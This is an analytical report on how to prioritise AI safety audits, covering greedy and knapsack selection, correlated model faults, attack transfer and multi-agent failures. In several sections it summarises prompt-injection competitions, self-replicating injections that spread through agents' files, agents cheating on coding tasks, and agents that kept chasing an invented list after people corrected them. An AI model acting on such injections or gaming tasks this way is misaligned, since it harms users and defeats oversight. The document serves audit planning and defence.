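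The recomputed rule can still make mistakes. Imagine an assistant that sends some requests to one base model and some to another. Auditing the assistant would avert 55 units of harm from each model's faults, 110 in all, while auditing either base model directly would avert 100. With two audits, the rule picks the assistant first and then one of the base models, which adds only 45, for a total of 155. Auditing both base models would have averted 200. But if P and NP are different, as is widely conjectured in computer science, no fast method can guarantee more than 63 percent of the best possible total in every case. *A Refined Analysis of Submodular Greedy* (2021) notes that this limit holds even for coverage problems, where the value is the total weight of the faults that at least one audit finds.

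### When costs differ

If audits have different costs, the planner can divide each audit's remaining value by its cost and recalculate after every choice. Ranking audits by value per dollar without recalculating can do very badly. Suppose a planner has $1 million to audit ten shopping chatbots built on one base model and an unrelated coding agent. Each chatbot audit costs $100,000. The first averts 21 units of harm, 20 of them from a fault all ten chatbots share, and each later one averts only 1 more. Auditing the agent costs $900,000 and averts 150 units. Per $100,000, the initial values are 21 units for a chatbot audit and about 17 for the agent's, so a planner using a fixed ranking would spend the whole budget on chatbots and avert 30 units. A planner who recalculates after the first chatbot audit would choose the agent next and avert 171.

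Recalculating isn't enough by itself. In the earlier case, where a one-week chatbot check crowded out a 100-week examination, the two audits didn't overlap, so recalculating would have changed nothing.

Khuller, Moss and Naor addressed this for coverage problems in 1999 with the remedy already described, comparing the greedy plan with the single most valuable audit. When audits overlap, this method's guarantee falls below half of the best possible value. Researchers took a long time to find out how far below, partly because some of the early proofs had errors. In November 2026, *Greedy+Singleton for knapsack-constrained monotone submodular maximization* established the exact guarantee, about 42.9 percent.

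A slower method restores the 63 percent guarantee. The planner starts from every affordable set of three audits, extends each by the density rule, and keeps the best result. *Tight Approximation Bounds for the Seminar Assignment Problem* (2016) credits Khuller, Moss and Naor with this kind of search for coverage problems and Sviridenko with extending it to every value function with diminishing returns. A shortlist of 50 systems has 19,600 sets of three, which a computer can handle easily, but a list of 1,000 has about 166 million.

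All these guarantees assume that returns diminish (the submodularity ratio measures how nearly they do) and that the planner knows how much each audit would add after any combination of the others. Meeting the second assumption is much harder than doing the computation, because it requires evidence about which faults the systems share.

### How alike are models' mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On a public leaderboard of 71 models, this happened 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On another public leaderboard, of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

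On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8, after adjusting for accuracy and other features. These increases are fairly small compared with the agreement rate of around 40 percent for models that shared neither. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) found a similar pattern in 17 models that answer questions about images. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families. Bugaud estimated that the 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three independent ones.

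Sorting systems by family therefore catches only part of the overlap. A planner who treats two systems as independent because they run on different companies' models, as D and E might, probably underestimates how many faults they share. The underestimate may be largest for the most capable systems. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared only models from different developers. After adjusting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone, they found that the more capable models made more similar mistakes.

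Some of this agreement may come from the questions. If one wrong answer is especially tempting, unrelated models will choose it, just as students in different schools do. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on what counts as independent and on which models and questions are compared. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, accounted for tempting answers by using other models' choices to estimate how popular each wrong answer was.

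Tieman and Markou tried to predict shared mistakes from ordinary chat. They compressed pairs of responses from 38 models together, as a computer compresses files, because texts with similar structure take up less space when compressed together. On all ten benchmarks, models whose responses had less structure in common also shared fewer wrong answers, but the correlation was modest, averaging −0.22. An auditor could use this method on closed models without special access, but only as a rough guide to where mistakes are likely to overlap.

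*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) also provides some evidence from programming. In its experiment, five coding agents, using 23 models, wrote 48 versions of the same program, and the versions had substantial failures in common. But none of these studies measured how much of the harm from one system's safety faults would disappear after an audit of another, which an audit planner needs to know. Shared mistakes on other tasks don't establish this, because two models can make the same mistakes in chemistry and still refuse different requests.

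### Attacks that carry over

Red-teaming competitions give more direct evidence. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models by hiding instructions in emails, files and web pages that an AI agent would read. The researchers then took 2,679 attacks that had worked on at least one model and tried them on all the others.

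How well an attack transferred depended heavily on which model it had already beaten. Attacks that had beaten the most robust model, Claude Opus 4.5, worked on each of the other models between 44 and 81 percent of the time. None of the attacks in the sample that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the models most vulnerable to attacks taken from other models, worked on Opus. Auditors can therefore learn a good deal about weaker systems by testing a well-defended one, but may learn almost nothing about stronger systems from a weak one.

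Those revealing attacks take many attempts to find. About one attempt in 200 succeeded against Opus, compared with one in 12 against the least robust model in the competition. Only 44 of the rerun attacks came from Opus, and the transfer rates may be inflated because contestants could adapt a trick that had worked on one model for use on another. The models are also about a year old. Still, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which covers an earlier competition with 1.8 million attempts, also found that attacks that worked on robust models transferred more often. It found that models from the same family or developer had similar weaknesses.

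When the same attack works on two companies' models, one company's fix doesn't protect the other's customers. The second audit keeps some of its value but should cost less, since the auditors can start with attacks that have already worked elsewhere. An auditing body with a small budget could keep a private library of such attacks and run them against every system on its list before deciding where to send a full team.

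Training models on another model's outputs can make their vulnerabilities more alike. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) measured this by counting how many attacks it takes to break every model in a group. Their search resembles the recomputed greedy rule. It looks for an attack that breaks as many models as possible, removes the models it broke, and repeats with the rest. They ran the search before and after training the group on text from DeepSeek-R1, and again after further training on text from Claude Opus 4.6.

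| Group | Attacks needed at first | After training on DeepSeek-R1 | After further training on Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, mostly Qwen | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Eight models from five developers | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |

These are averages over many harmful requests, and a better search might need fewer attacks. Part of the fall could come from each model getting weaker individually, but this doesn't seem to be the main reason. In a third group of ten small models, individual robustness fell by 5 percent, while the number of attacks needed to break 85 percent of the group fell by 15 percent. A planner who groups systems only by base model would miss this kind of overlap, because the eight models still have different names and developers.

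### How many systems share a base model?

Overlap matters much more when products are built on the same base model, as is common with open models, whose weights anybody can download. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 leading open models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. In February 2026, 69 percent of newly uploaded adaptations used a model from Alibaba's Qwen family as their base, and 11 percent used Meta's Llama.

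That doesn't mean that 69 percent of products share one set of faults. Qwen is a large family, with 66 models in its Qwen3 series alone, and many uploads never become products. The count also omits models that companies adapt privately. Lambert and Brand also report that on OpenRouter, a service that runs models for paying customers, DeepSeek handled 31 percent of the text processed by leading open models in January 2026 and Xiaomi 27 percent. Qwen leads in adaptations, but a planner who counted use would start with DeepSeek. Use is closer to exposure, though OpenRouter's customers may not be typical. Both measures leave out closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini.

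Even so, the concentration is high enough to distort a static ranking. If a list of open-model products had the same mix as the new adaptations, and their scores were unrelated to their base model, about seven of the top ten would belong to the Qwen family. If being built on Qwen raised a product's score, the share would be higher.

### What an audit of the base model misses

The argument for concentrating on shared parts fails if the most serious faults arise later, when a company adapts the model. Fine-tuning (further training for a particular job) can weaken a model's safety training even when the new data are harmless. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, also found that trivial changes to the fine-tuning procedure made a surprising difference to safety scores. Two companies could therefore fine-tune the same model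 on the same data and end up with products that differ in safety.

The effect varies from one adaptation to the next. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), fine-tuning raised the rate of unsafe responses to high-risk medical questions from 20.7 to 26.9 percent in a Qwen model, whereas a medical version of a Llama model got only slightly worse. Models can also be adapted repeatedly. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7 percent of downloads on Hugging Face go to models at least two rounds of adaptation away from the original.

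Tools can have a similar effect. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) compared models with and without tools in a simulation of financial transactions. Giving them tools changed how safely they behaved, even though their instructions stayed the same. An audit of the base model in a chat window would not have caught this change.

A family name is an even weaker guide when it covers several generations. Ozer, Demir and Akbas (2026), in *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence*, gave 44 versions from six families programming tasks that they could complete only by cheating. Family accounted for 31 percent of the differences between versions, and the rest were within families. In several families, a new version cheated far less than the one before it. An audit of last year's model may therefore overlap very little with an audit of this year's,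 even if both models have the same name.

The important quantity for planning is *r*, the share of an audit's value that disappears after a related audit. In the five-system example, auditing B is worth 80 at first and 10 after an audit of A, so *r* is 70/80, or 0.875. If the systems in the family shared less but each audit was still worth 80 at first, auditing A, B and C would avert 240 − 160*r*, while auditing A, D and E would still avert 160. The two plans are equal at *r* = 0.5, so the planner only needs to know whether *r* is above or below 0.5 to choose between them.

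| True overlap, *r* | A, B and C | A, D and E |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 192 | 160 |
| 0.5 | 160 | 160 |
| 0.875 | 100 | 160 |

Ignoring an overlap of 0.875 loses 60 units, while assuming that overlap when the true value is 0.3 loses 32. In this example, wrongly spreading audits across families loses less than ignoring the overlap.

Part of *r* takes little work to measure. After auditing A, the team can try every attack that worked on A against B and C, and count how many work there too. This shows which of A's faults the others share, but not how much harm B's own faults could do. Without that, the planner can't tell whether the shared faults are most of the problem or only a small part. To find out, someone has to audit at least one more product in the family from scratch.

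### Base models first, or a sample from each family?

An auditor could examine a family's base model or a few of the products built on it. If both kinds of audit were equally good at finding the shared fault, auditing a product would be better. In the example, auditing the base model averts 70 units and auditing product A averts 80, because the auditors also find A's own faults.

But a product can hide faults in its base model. A's safety filter may block an attack that would succeed against B, which has no filter. Suppose auditors with direct access to the base model have a 90 percent chance of finding the shared fault, and auditors working through A have a 60 percent chance. The base audit is then worth 0.9 × 70 = 63 units, and the audit of A is worth 0.6 × 70 + 10 = 52. The audit of A is worth more only if its chance of finding the shared fault is above about 76 percent.

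The base audit makes most sense when one company controls the model and can fix it for everyone. With open weights, the original developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it, so part of the 70 units may never be gained. Then it is more attractive to audit the products with the most users, because their developers can act on the findings themselves.

Results from one model family may also be useless for another. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested how well an auditor could predict which part of an AI agent's input is easiest to attack. For a family with no earlier results, the predictions were worse than testing the same part every time. With earlier results from the same family, including the model's own results on other kinds of task, the predictions closed 46 percent of the gap between that fixed test and always choosing the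 weakest part. Five quick probes of the model itself closed about 73 percent of the gap. This is a reason to run at least a short test on each system, even when its base model is familiar.

A small sample can be enough to estimate overlap. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which studied how fine-tuning weakens safety, typically selected three or four adaptations of each base model and deliberately mixed methods and uses. But a sample that size is too small to show that a whole family is free of serious faults. If 30 percent of the products on a base model have a serious fault of their own, there is a 34 percent chance that three chosen at random will all lack such a fault. With ten products, the chance falls to 3 percent, but ten full audits would use up most budgets.

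For a large family whose base model has a single owner, a reasonable plan is to audit the base model first, then fully audit two or three products that differ as much as possible in their fine-tuning and tools. The rest get the replayed attacks and a few probes. If the full audits mostly turn up faults already found in the base model, the team can move on to another family. If most of the faults are new, the remaining products should go back on the list at close to their original values.

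In the EU, this plan would usually have the AI Office audit the base model and national authorities audit other companies' products. Unless they exchange findings, the Office can't learn how much its audit missed, and national authorities may pay to find the same fault again.

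## When audits are worth more together: chains of connected systems

Shared faults make a second audit worth less, but connections between systems can have the opposite effect. Suppose a company has three AI assistants that can all open the same customer database, and each has a fault that lets an attacker read it. The database is protected only when all three are repaired, because an attacker can use any assistant that still has its fault. Such audits are complementary, meaning they are worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Mathematicians call such a value function supermodular.

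Audits can also be complementary because some faults appear only when two systems run together. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives a small formal example with two agents. One can send numbers but never runs a program, and the other halts whenever it is alone. Each is safe on every possible input, so an auditor who tested them separately would pass both, but together they can run a forbidden program.

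Other connections make the benefits of audits overlap. If a malicious instruction can do damage only by passing from an email assistant to a payment agent, repairing either one stops it, and repairing the other adds little. The three assistants, however, are alternative routes to the same harm, so the company has to close all of them. A planner who knows only that two systems are connected can't tell whether auditing both is worth more or less than the sum of the two audits' separate values.

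### How the greedy rule fails

Suppose a planner can afford two audits from a list of four systems, and each audit costs 1.

| Audits | Harm averted |
|---|---|
| A alone | 0.1 |
| B alone | 0.1 |
| A and B | 10 |
| C alone | 1 |
| D alone | 1 |
| C and D | 2 |

A planner who ranks the systems only once will pick C and D and avert 2 units of harm, whereas auditing A and B would have averted 10.

The recomputed greedy rule, which worked well when audits overlapped, makes the same mistake. It selects C first. After recalculation, A and B are still worth 0.1 each and D is worth 1, so it selects D. Auditing A would raise the value of auditing B to 9.9, but the rule counts only the immediate gain from the next audit, so it never selects A.

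The loss has no limit. If A and B were worth 1,000 together, the rule would still pick C and D and get 0.2 percent of the best possible value. Comparing the greedy plan with the most valuable single audit doesn't help, because no single audit is worth more than 1. The planner could compare every pair. But if the harm stopped only after auditors had dealt with five systems, the planner would have to compare sets of five, and a list of 100 systems has about 75 million such sets.

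### Putting travel back into vaccine allocation

Vaccine planners have the same problem when people travel. Jozani and colleagues avoided it by assuming that nobody moves between states. *Analyzing greedy vaccine allocation algorithms for metapopulation disease models* (Keithley, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2025) models counties linked by commuters. Before the outbreak spreads, a planner divides a limited number of vaccine shipments among the counties, either to avert as many infections as possible or to lower the counties' infection peaks.

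This problem is provably very hard in the worst case. For example, suppose travellers go from one infected town to several gateway towns, and from those to some large cities. The disease infects everyone it can reach. A city is safe only if the planner vaccinates everyone in every gateway that sends people to it, so vaccinating only one of a city's two gateways does not protect it.

The planner has enough vaccine for all but a few of the gateways and must choose which ones to leave without it, so that as many cities as possible receive no travellers from them. Computer scientists already knew this problem in another form, which is to choose a given number of sets that have as many members as possible in common. Under a common assumption about the limits of computing, no fast method can guarantee any fixed share of the best result. An audit planner would face the same problem if each product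 were safe only once auditors had cleared every outside tool it relies on.

Real problems may be much easier than this one. The submodularity ratio, β, measures how far a value function is from having diminishing returns. In audit terms, where *f*(*S*) is again the harm averted by auditing the set *S*, it is

$$\beta = \min_{S \subseteq T,\; i \notin T} \frac{f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)}{f(T \cup \{i\}) - f(T)}.$$

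The fraction is what an audit adds to a short list divided by what it adds to a longer list that contains the short one. β is the lowest value of this fraction across all audits and all such pairs of lists. If returns always diminish, β is 1. In the four-system example, auditing B adds 0.1 to an empty list and 9.9 to a list with A on it, so β is about 0.01.

When all audits cost the same, the recomputed rule gets at least 1 − *e*<sup>−β</sup> of the best possible value. The proof changes one step from the case of diminishing returns, where at least one of the best plan's *k* audits must close at least 1/*k* of the remaining gap by itself. Here, an audit may be worth up to 1/β times as much alongside other audits as it is alone, so the best next audit closes at least β/*k* of the gap.

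| Submodularity ratio, β | Guaranteed share of the best value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 39% |
| 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 1% |

Keithley and colleagues derived this guarantee for the simplest rule they tried, which assigns one shipment at a time to the county that would gain most from it. They then tested the rule on New Hampshire (10 counties), Iowa (99) and Texas (254), with enough vaccine for 10 to 60 percent of the population. They simulated a milder disease and a more infectious one, which without vaccination would infect about 20 percent and 70 percent of people, respectively.

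New Hampshire is small enough for a computer to find the best plan by exhaustive search. They did this for eight cases, and the simple rule's results, as a share of the best possible, were:

| Vaccine for | Aim | Milder disease | More infectious disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of people | Avert infections | 79.0% | 99.0% |
| 10% of people | Lower peaks | 99.7% | 96.3% |
| 40% of people | Avert infections | 100% | 99.9% |
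| 40% of people | Lower peaks | 100% | 99.97% |

Seven of the eight results are close to the optimum. The eighth is poor, and it came with a small budget, as is usual in auditing. In that case, a slower version of the rule, which tries every starting allocation to up to three counties before continuing greedily, reached 99.8 percent. One would expect this if a few counties were worth much more together, as A and B are, though the paper doesn't give the cause.

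Iowa and Texas are too large for an exhaustive search, so the researchers estimated a version of the submodularity ratio for each run. This ratio is the sum of the gains from raising each county separately to its level in the best plan, divided by the gain from raising them all at once. For the simple rule, the estimates ranged from 1.02 to 2.66 across the three states, which would guarantee at least 63 percent of the best value. These estimates are weaker evidence than the New Hampshire comparison because the best plan is unknown, so the researchers had to sample possible plans, and they give no margin of error. The published estimates are also for a 60 percent budget, whereas the rule did badly at 10 percent.

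The rule did at least as well as every simple alternative in all three states. In Texas, it prevented up to nearly 2 million more infections than dividing the vaccine by population. In New Hampshire, dividing by population sometimes worked just as well.

The best plan for a small supply may again be a poor starting point for the best plan for a larger one. *Optimal vaccination* (2021) describes a population of identical groups in which the best plan sometimes gives a group less vaccine as the total supply grows.

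### Nobody can simulate an audit plan

The greedy rule worked well in these experiments because a simulator could estimate the value of any allocation. In New Hampshire, with vaccine for 20 percent of people, the simple rule required 6,670 simulated epidemics, which took 8 to 17 minutes. An audit planner would need only 955 valuations to choose ten systems from a list of 100. But each valuation would require predicting how much harm a whole network of AI systems would cause after auditors had examined a particular set of them.

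Nothing comparable exists for AI systems. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls for simulations of networks of AI agents. The main difficulty it identifies is that a simulation must be realistic enough to predict anything but simple enough to run. It suggests training small models to stand in for larger ones in a restricted domain.

More than a year later, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, still found that existing tests use simplified simulations and that what they measure differs widely from what happens in deployment. The number of states a group of agents can be in grows combinatorially with its size. The same starting point can also lead to different outcomes, so testers have to repeat each run. If each of the 955 valuations took 20 runs, the planner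 would need 19,100 runs. When the agents belong to several companies, no company can build an accurate copy of the others' agents.

Epidemiologists can sometimes measure the submodularity ratio β without finding the best plan. *Parameter Estimation in Epidemic Spread Networks Using Limited Measurements* (2021) calculates a lower limit on it for a planner who decides where to test people for a virus or for antibodies. This is a close parallel to auditing, because both budgets buy information. But the calculation relies on equations for how the disease spreads through a known network. Auditors have no equivalent, so they can't tell whether β is near 1 or near 0.01.

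### A value for every pair

A planner without a simulator could try to add the connections to the knapsack formula directly:

$$\text{maximise } \sum_i v_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} q_{ij} x_i x_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i c_i x_i \le B.$$

This is the quadratic knapsack problem. The pair term *q<sub>ij</sub>* counts only if the plan includes both audits. It is positive if the audits are complementary, negative if they overlap, and zero if they are independent. In the four-system example, *q<sub>AB</sub>* is 9.8 and the rest are zero, so auditing A and B is worth 0.1 + 0.1 + 9.8 = 10. *Who Should Get Vaccinated?* (Kitagawa and Wang, 2020) uses similar pair terms to allocate vaccine across a network. Such a formula has diminishing returns only if none of the pair terms is positive.

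The quadratic version is harder to solve than the ordinary knapsack problem, and the dynamic programming table no longer gives an exact answer. *A steady-state genetic algorithm with multi-ratio seeding and pair exchange* (Srivastava, Verma and Singh, 2026) reviews progress on versions without negative pair terms. Exact methods have solved problems with up to about 1,500 items, and approximate methods can handle 10,000.

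Ranking by value per unit of cost can also make these methods miss better selections. Srivastava and colleagues found cases where dividing by cost never produced the best known mix of cheap and expensive items, while dividing by a different power of cost found it directly. They also found plans that no single swap could improve but that exchanging two items for two others could. Their program tries several powers and looks for such exchanges. On 144 large test problems, it improved the best known answer in 20 and matched it in the rest.

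An older method may suit audit bodies better. In *A Fast and Effective Breakpoints Heuristic Algorithm for the Quadratic Knapsack Problem*, Hochbaum, Baumann and colleagues (2024) first ignore the budget and subtract a penalty from a plan's value for each unit of cost. In the four-system example, at any penalty between 1 and 5 the best choice is A and B together, because their combined value is 5 per unit of cost, while C and D offer only 1. As the penalty falls, the method adds systems to the chosen set without removing any. Each of these sets is the best plan for a budget equal to its cost, so a planner with an uncertain budget can work through them in order. A budget that falls between the costs of two sets needs a greedy step, and the resulting plan may be far from optimal.

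The theoretical guarantees are poor. For problems without negative pair terms, Taylor's *Approximation of the Quadratic Knapsack Problem* (2015) gives a method whose answer can fall short of the best by a factor of roughly *n*<sup>2/5</sup>, where *n* is the number of items, or about six for 100 systems, ignoring constants. Audit lists will usually contain both overlapping and complementary pairs. For such lists, *Approximating Quadratic 0-1 Programming via SOCP* (2013) cites a proof that no fast method can guarantee any fixed share of the best value unless P equals NP.

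Estimating the pair terms is a bigger obstacle than solving the problem. A list of 100 systems has 4,950 pairs, and a list of 1,000 has 499,500. At one pair per working day, one person would need more than 20 years to estimate all the pairs for 100 systems. Most pairs are presumably unconnected. If each of the 100 systems were directly connected to three others, the planner would need to test only 150 pairs for complementary effects, but would first need a map of the connections.

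Even exact pair terms can give the wrong total. Repairing only one or two of the three assistants with access to the customer database protects nothing, so each audit's individual value and every pair term are zero, and the formula gives zero for all three audits together. The formula can also fail when audits overlap. In the earlier example of three products on one base model, each pair term is −70, so the formula gives 240 − 210 = 30 for all three audits, when they are worth 100.

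Dependencies among three or more parts may be common. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) examined 900 records of AI systems completing tasks with several tools. In 42.6 percent of the records, some step needed several capabilities at once. These were ordinary tasks, so the figure doesn't show how often such combinations are dangerous. Spera has a patent pending on a method for checking such dependencies.

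### What researchers have shown in tests

The best measurement of how faults interact comes from an experiment on single agents. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) planted four kinds of hazard in the surroundings of agents built on 16 models and counted how many tasks the agents still completed. When the hazards were planted one at a time, the reductions in the pass rate added up to 67.3 percentage points. When all four were planted together, the pass rate fell by only 38.2 points, because a task that has already failed can't fail again.

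This makes the repairs complementary. If somebody removes the hazards one by one, the last removal recovers 16.8 points on average, a quarter of 67.3. The first three removals recover the other 21.4 points, or about 7 each. A planner who tested one repair while the other hazards remained would undervalue the full set. Of the kinds of failure seen with all four hazards, 18.9 percent never occurred with any one of them alone. The experiment measured completed tasks, though, and a failed task is often harmless.

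Small errors can also add up along a chain. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, then asked it ten factual questions about each version. It answered about 96 percent correctly at first and under 60 percent by the eighth rewrite. An auditor who checked only one step might well accept the loss of roughly 6 percent per rewrite. GPT-3.5 is outdated, and current models probably lose less at each step.

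Other tests show harmful content spreading from agent to agent. Hammond and colleagues describe work in which one manipulated image spread through a simulated network of up to a million agents during their ordinary exchanges. The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (August 2026) reported that researchers at Anthropic and EPFL, a Swiss university, had shown text spreading through instruction files that agents keep between sessions. A one-paragraph warning cut the spread to almost nothing. If such a simple defence works generally, developers can add it to every agent without waiting for an audit.

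OpenAI disclosed a similar result in September. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that the company's automated red-teaming system found hidden instructions that made agents copy those instructions into their own emails and files. OpenAI saw no effect outside the simulated tools.

Researchers disagree about how much the connections between agents matter compared with the agents. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) argues that safety depends mainly on the pattern of connections. It shows that changing the order in which models give their judgments can change the group's answer, and that early judgments spread whether or not they are right. Reid and colleagues also want tests of whole systems, but they give more weight to the reliability of each agent. They cite a study of agents working as planner, executor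 and critic, in which a flawed plan at the first step was the best predictor of failure and the later agents corrected few of the errors. In a chain like that, an auditor with time to check only one agent should probably choose the planner.

### What has happened in use

Observed incidents are much rarer than demonstrations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) said in February that evidence of failures between agents in deployed systems "remains limited". One reason is that companies seldom publish failures they catch internally. Reid and colleagues point out that public databases mostly record harms that have already become news.

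Another reason is that companies haven't connected many agents yet. Reid and colleagues consulted firms in mid-2026 and found that few were deliberately building systems of cooperating agents. Coding tools that hand work to several helpers were an exception. Elsewhere, agents mostly encountered one another by accident, through shared documents, calendars and code.

The clearest case they describe comes from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts while four agents were organising an event. Another agent, Claude Sonnet, created an empty file with the list's name, and every agent that found the file took it as proof that the list existed. They searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. The error spread even though the agents ran on different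 companies' models. This was an experiment and the only harm was wasted time, but nobody had planted the error.

GeekPark's *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (2026) relays a Reuters report of a more serious case, in which OpenAI's own agents left notes for one another on a small public wiki, in more than 15,000 edits. An auditor who tested one of those agents alone would have had no reason to look at the wiki.

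These cases show that failures do pass between deployed AI systems, but there are too few cases to estimate how often this happens or how much harm it does. A planner can use them to decide which connections to look for, such as shared files and public pages that agents can edit, but not to set values for *q<sub>ij</sub>*.

### Auditing a group as one item

A planner who suspects that several systems are complementary can list them as a single item. In the four-system example, A and B become one item that costs 2 and averts 10, or 5 per unit of cost. C and D avert 1 per unit of cost, so even a static ranking now finds the best plan. The planner only has to estimate one value for the group, not every term inside it. A and B can also stay on the list as separate items, as long as the plan doesn't count either one twice.

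The group audit has to test the systems together. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends this even when each agent has passed its own evaluation, as well as tests across deployments that share models, tools or infrastructure. Reid and colleagues suggest starting with a few agents in a closed environment and gradually making it more realistic. The testers introduce faults where one agent hands work to another, such as a corrupted output or a missing helper, and see whether the system contains or amplifies them.

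Groups need to stay small. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) warns that each additional agent exponentially increases the number of tests required. Large groups also weaken the guarantee for ranking, which falls as the largest item's share of the budget grows. Grouping four first-level audits at $600,000 each would create an item that takes 24 percent of a $10 million budget, so the guarantee would fall from 94 percent to 76 percent of the best value.

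Drawing the boundary of a group is difficult because connections can change while the systems are running. Reid and colleagues describe a test by the security firm Zenity Labs in which hidden instructions made an agent set up a new chat connection that let an attacker's bot send it messages. A map of the group made the day before would not have shown that connection. A planner can start with systems that share credentials, files or the power to give each other instructions, and leave out weaker links, but this will put some complementary pairs in different groups.

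Who controls the systems matters as much as how they are connected. If one company runs them all, it can give auditors access to the whole group, which comes close to the company-wide audit that Brundage and colleagues want. If several companies run them, each has to agree to the audit. If five developers decide independently and each has an 80 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that all five agree is 33 percent. A marketplace or shared platform could make joint testing a condition of membership, as Reid and colleagues propose.

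Even when everyone consents, the auditors don't have to commit the whole group's budget at once. If the audits cost about the same, the auditors should usually start with the system whose fault is least likely to be repaired. If A's developer refuses to fix the fault in A, auditing B is worth only 0.1, and the planner can spend the remaining money on C.

Auditors may have no complete group to audit when agents deal with strangers on the open internet. They can still test one company's agent against simulated counterparts, including hostile ones, but the result will depend on how well they guess what the real counterparts will do.

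## Whether vulnerability indicators measure what the ranking needs

The calculation starts with a number for each system, however the planner treats overlaps and connections between systems. The audit proposal takes these numbers from vulnerability indicators. Several indicators could be used, but each covers only part of what makes an audit valuable.

| Indicator | What it can show | What it leaves out |
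|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate: the share of attack attempts that a judge counts as having produced the forbidden behaviour | How easily a given set of attacks gets past the safeguards | Other attacks, and how much harm would follow |
| Safety benchmark score | How often a model behaves badly on a fixed set of requests | The filters, tools and users of the finished product |
| Capability score | How much damage the system could do | Whether its safeguards prevent the damage |
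| Training compute | Roughly how capable the model is, before anyone tests it | Everything developers do to the model afterwards |
| Number of users | How many people a fault could reach | Whether there is a fault |
| Access to tools | What the system can do without a person's help | How well it uses that power |
| Incident count | Harm that has already happened | Unreported harm, and whether someone has fixed the cause |
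| Grade of the developer's practices | How carefully the developer looks for faults and repairs them | The state of any particular system |

Capability, compute, users and tools all concern exposure in the five-factor formula for an audit's value. Attack success rates and benchmark scores mostly concern the chance of a fault. Only the grade of a developer's practices gives much indication of whether anyone will act on a finding. A careless developer's systems probably have more faults, which makes an audit worth more, but the developer is also less likely to repair them, which makes it worth less. A planner therefore can't tell from the grade alone whether to move a system up or down the list.

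Training compute also can't rank products that run on the same model, because they all have the same figure. A benchmark score for the bare model has the same problem.

### Reliability and validity

An indicator is reliable if repeating the measurement gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too heavy is reliable but not valid.

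Reliability is easier to test than validity because it only takes a second measurement. Testing validity takes an independent record of harm, which auditors mostly don't have. This is probably why much of the research from 2026 tests only whether two versions of a safety test rank the same models in the same order.

Researchers answer it with rank correlations. Kendall's τ (tau) looks at every pair of models. If *C* is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order and *D* is the number they put in opposite orders, then

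$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}.$$

Four models make six pairs. If two rankings order five of the pairs the same way and one differently, Kendall's τ is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and near 0 for unrelated ones. Spearman's ρ (rho) uses the same scale but is based on how many places each model moves between the two rankings, with extra weight on large moves.

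Kendall's *W* measures how closely three or more rankings agree. It is calculated from the sum of each model's ranks across all the tests. If the tests rank the models similarly, some models have very low totals and others very high ones, and *W* is close to 1. If high ranks on one test cancel out low ranks on another, the totals are similar and *W* is close to 0.

The knapsack method also needs values that are proportional to the harm averted, because it divides value by cost. A value of 20 has to mean twice as much averted harm as a value of 10. If the values only put the systems in the right order, a planner can compare audits that cost the same but can't decide whether a system one place higher is worth an audit that costs twice as much.

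### One set of answers, many scores

In a typical safety benchmark, a model receives harmful requests and a second model, the judge, decides whether each answer is harmful. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) measured how much the result depends on the judge's instructions. Zhang collected six models' answers to the 400 requests in HarmBench, a widely used benchmark, and had one judge score the same answers under 12 sets of instructions, all of which defined harm the same way.

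DeepSeek V3's rate of harmful answers ranged from 13.3 percent under one set of instructions to 37.5 percent under another. Most of the variation came from surface wording. Two sets that differed only in how they phrased the same kind of assessment could give rates 20 percentage points apart.

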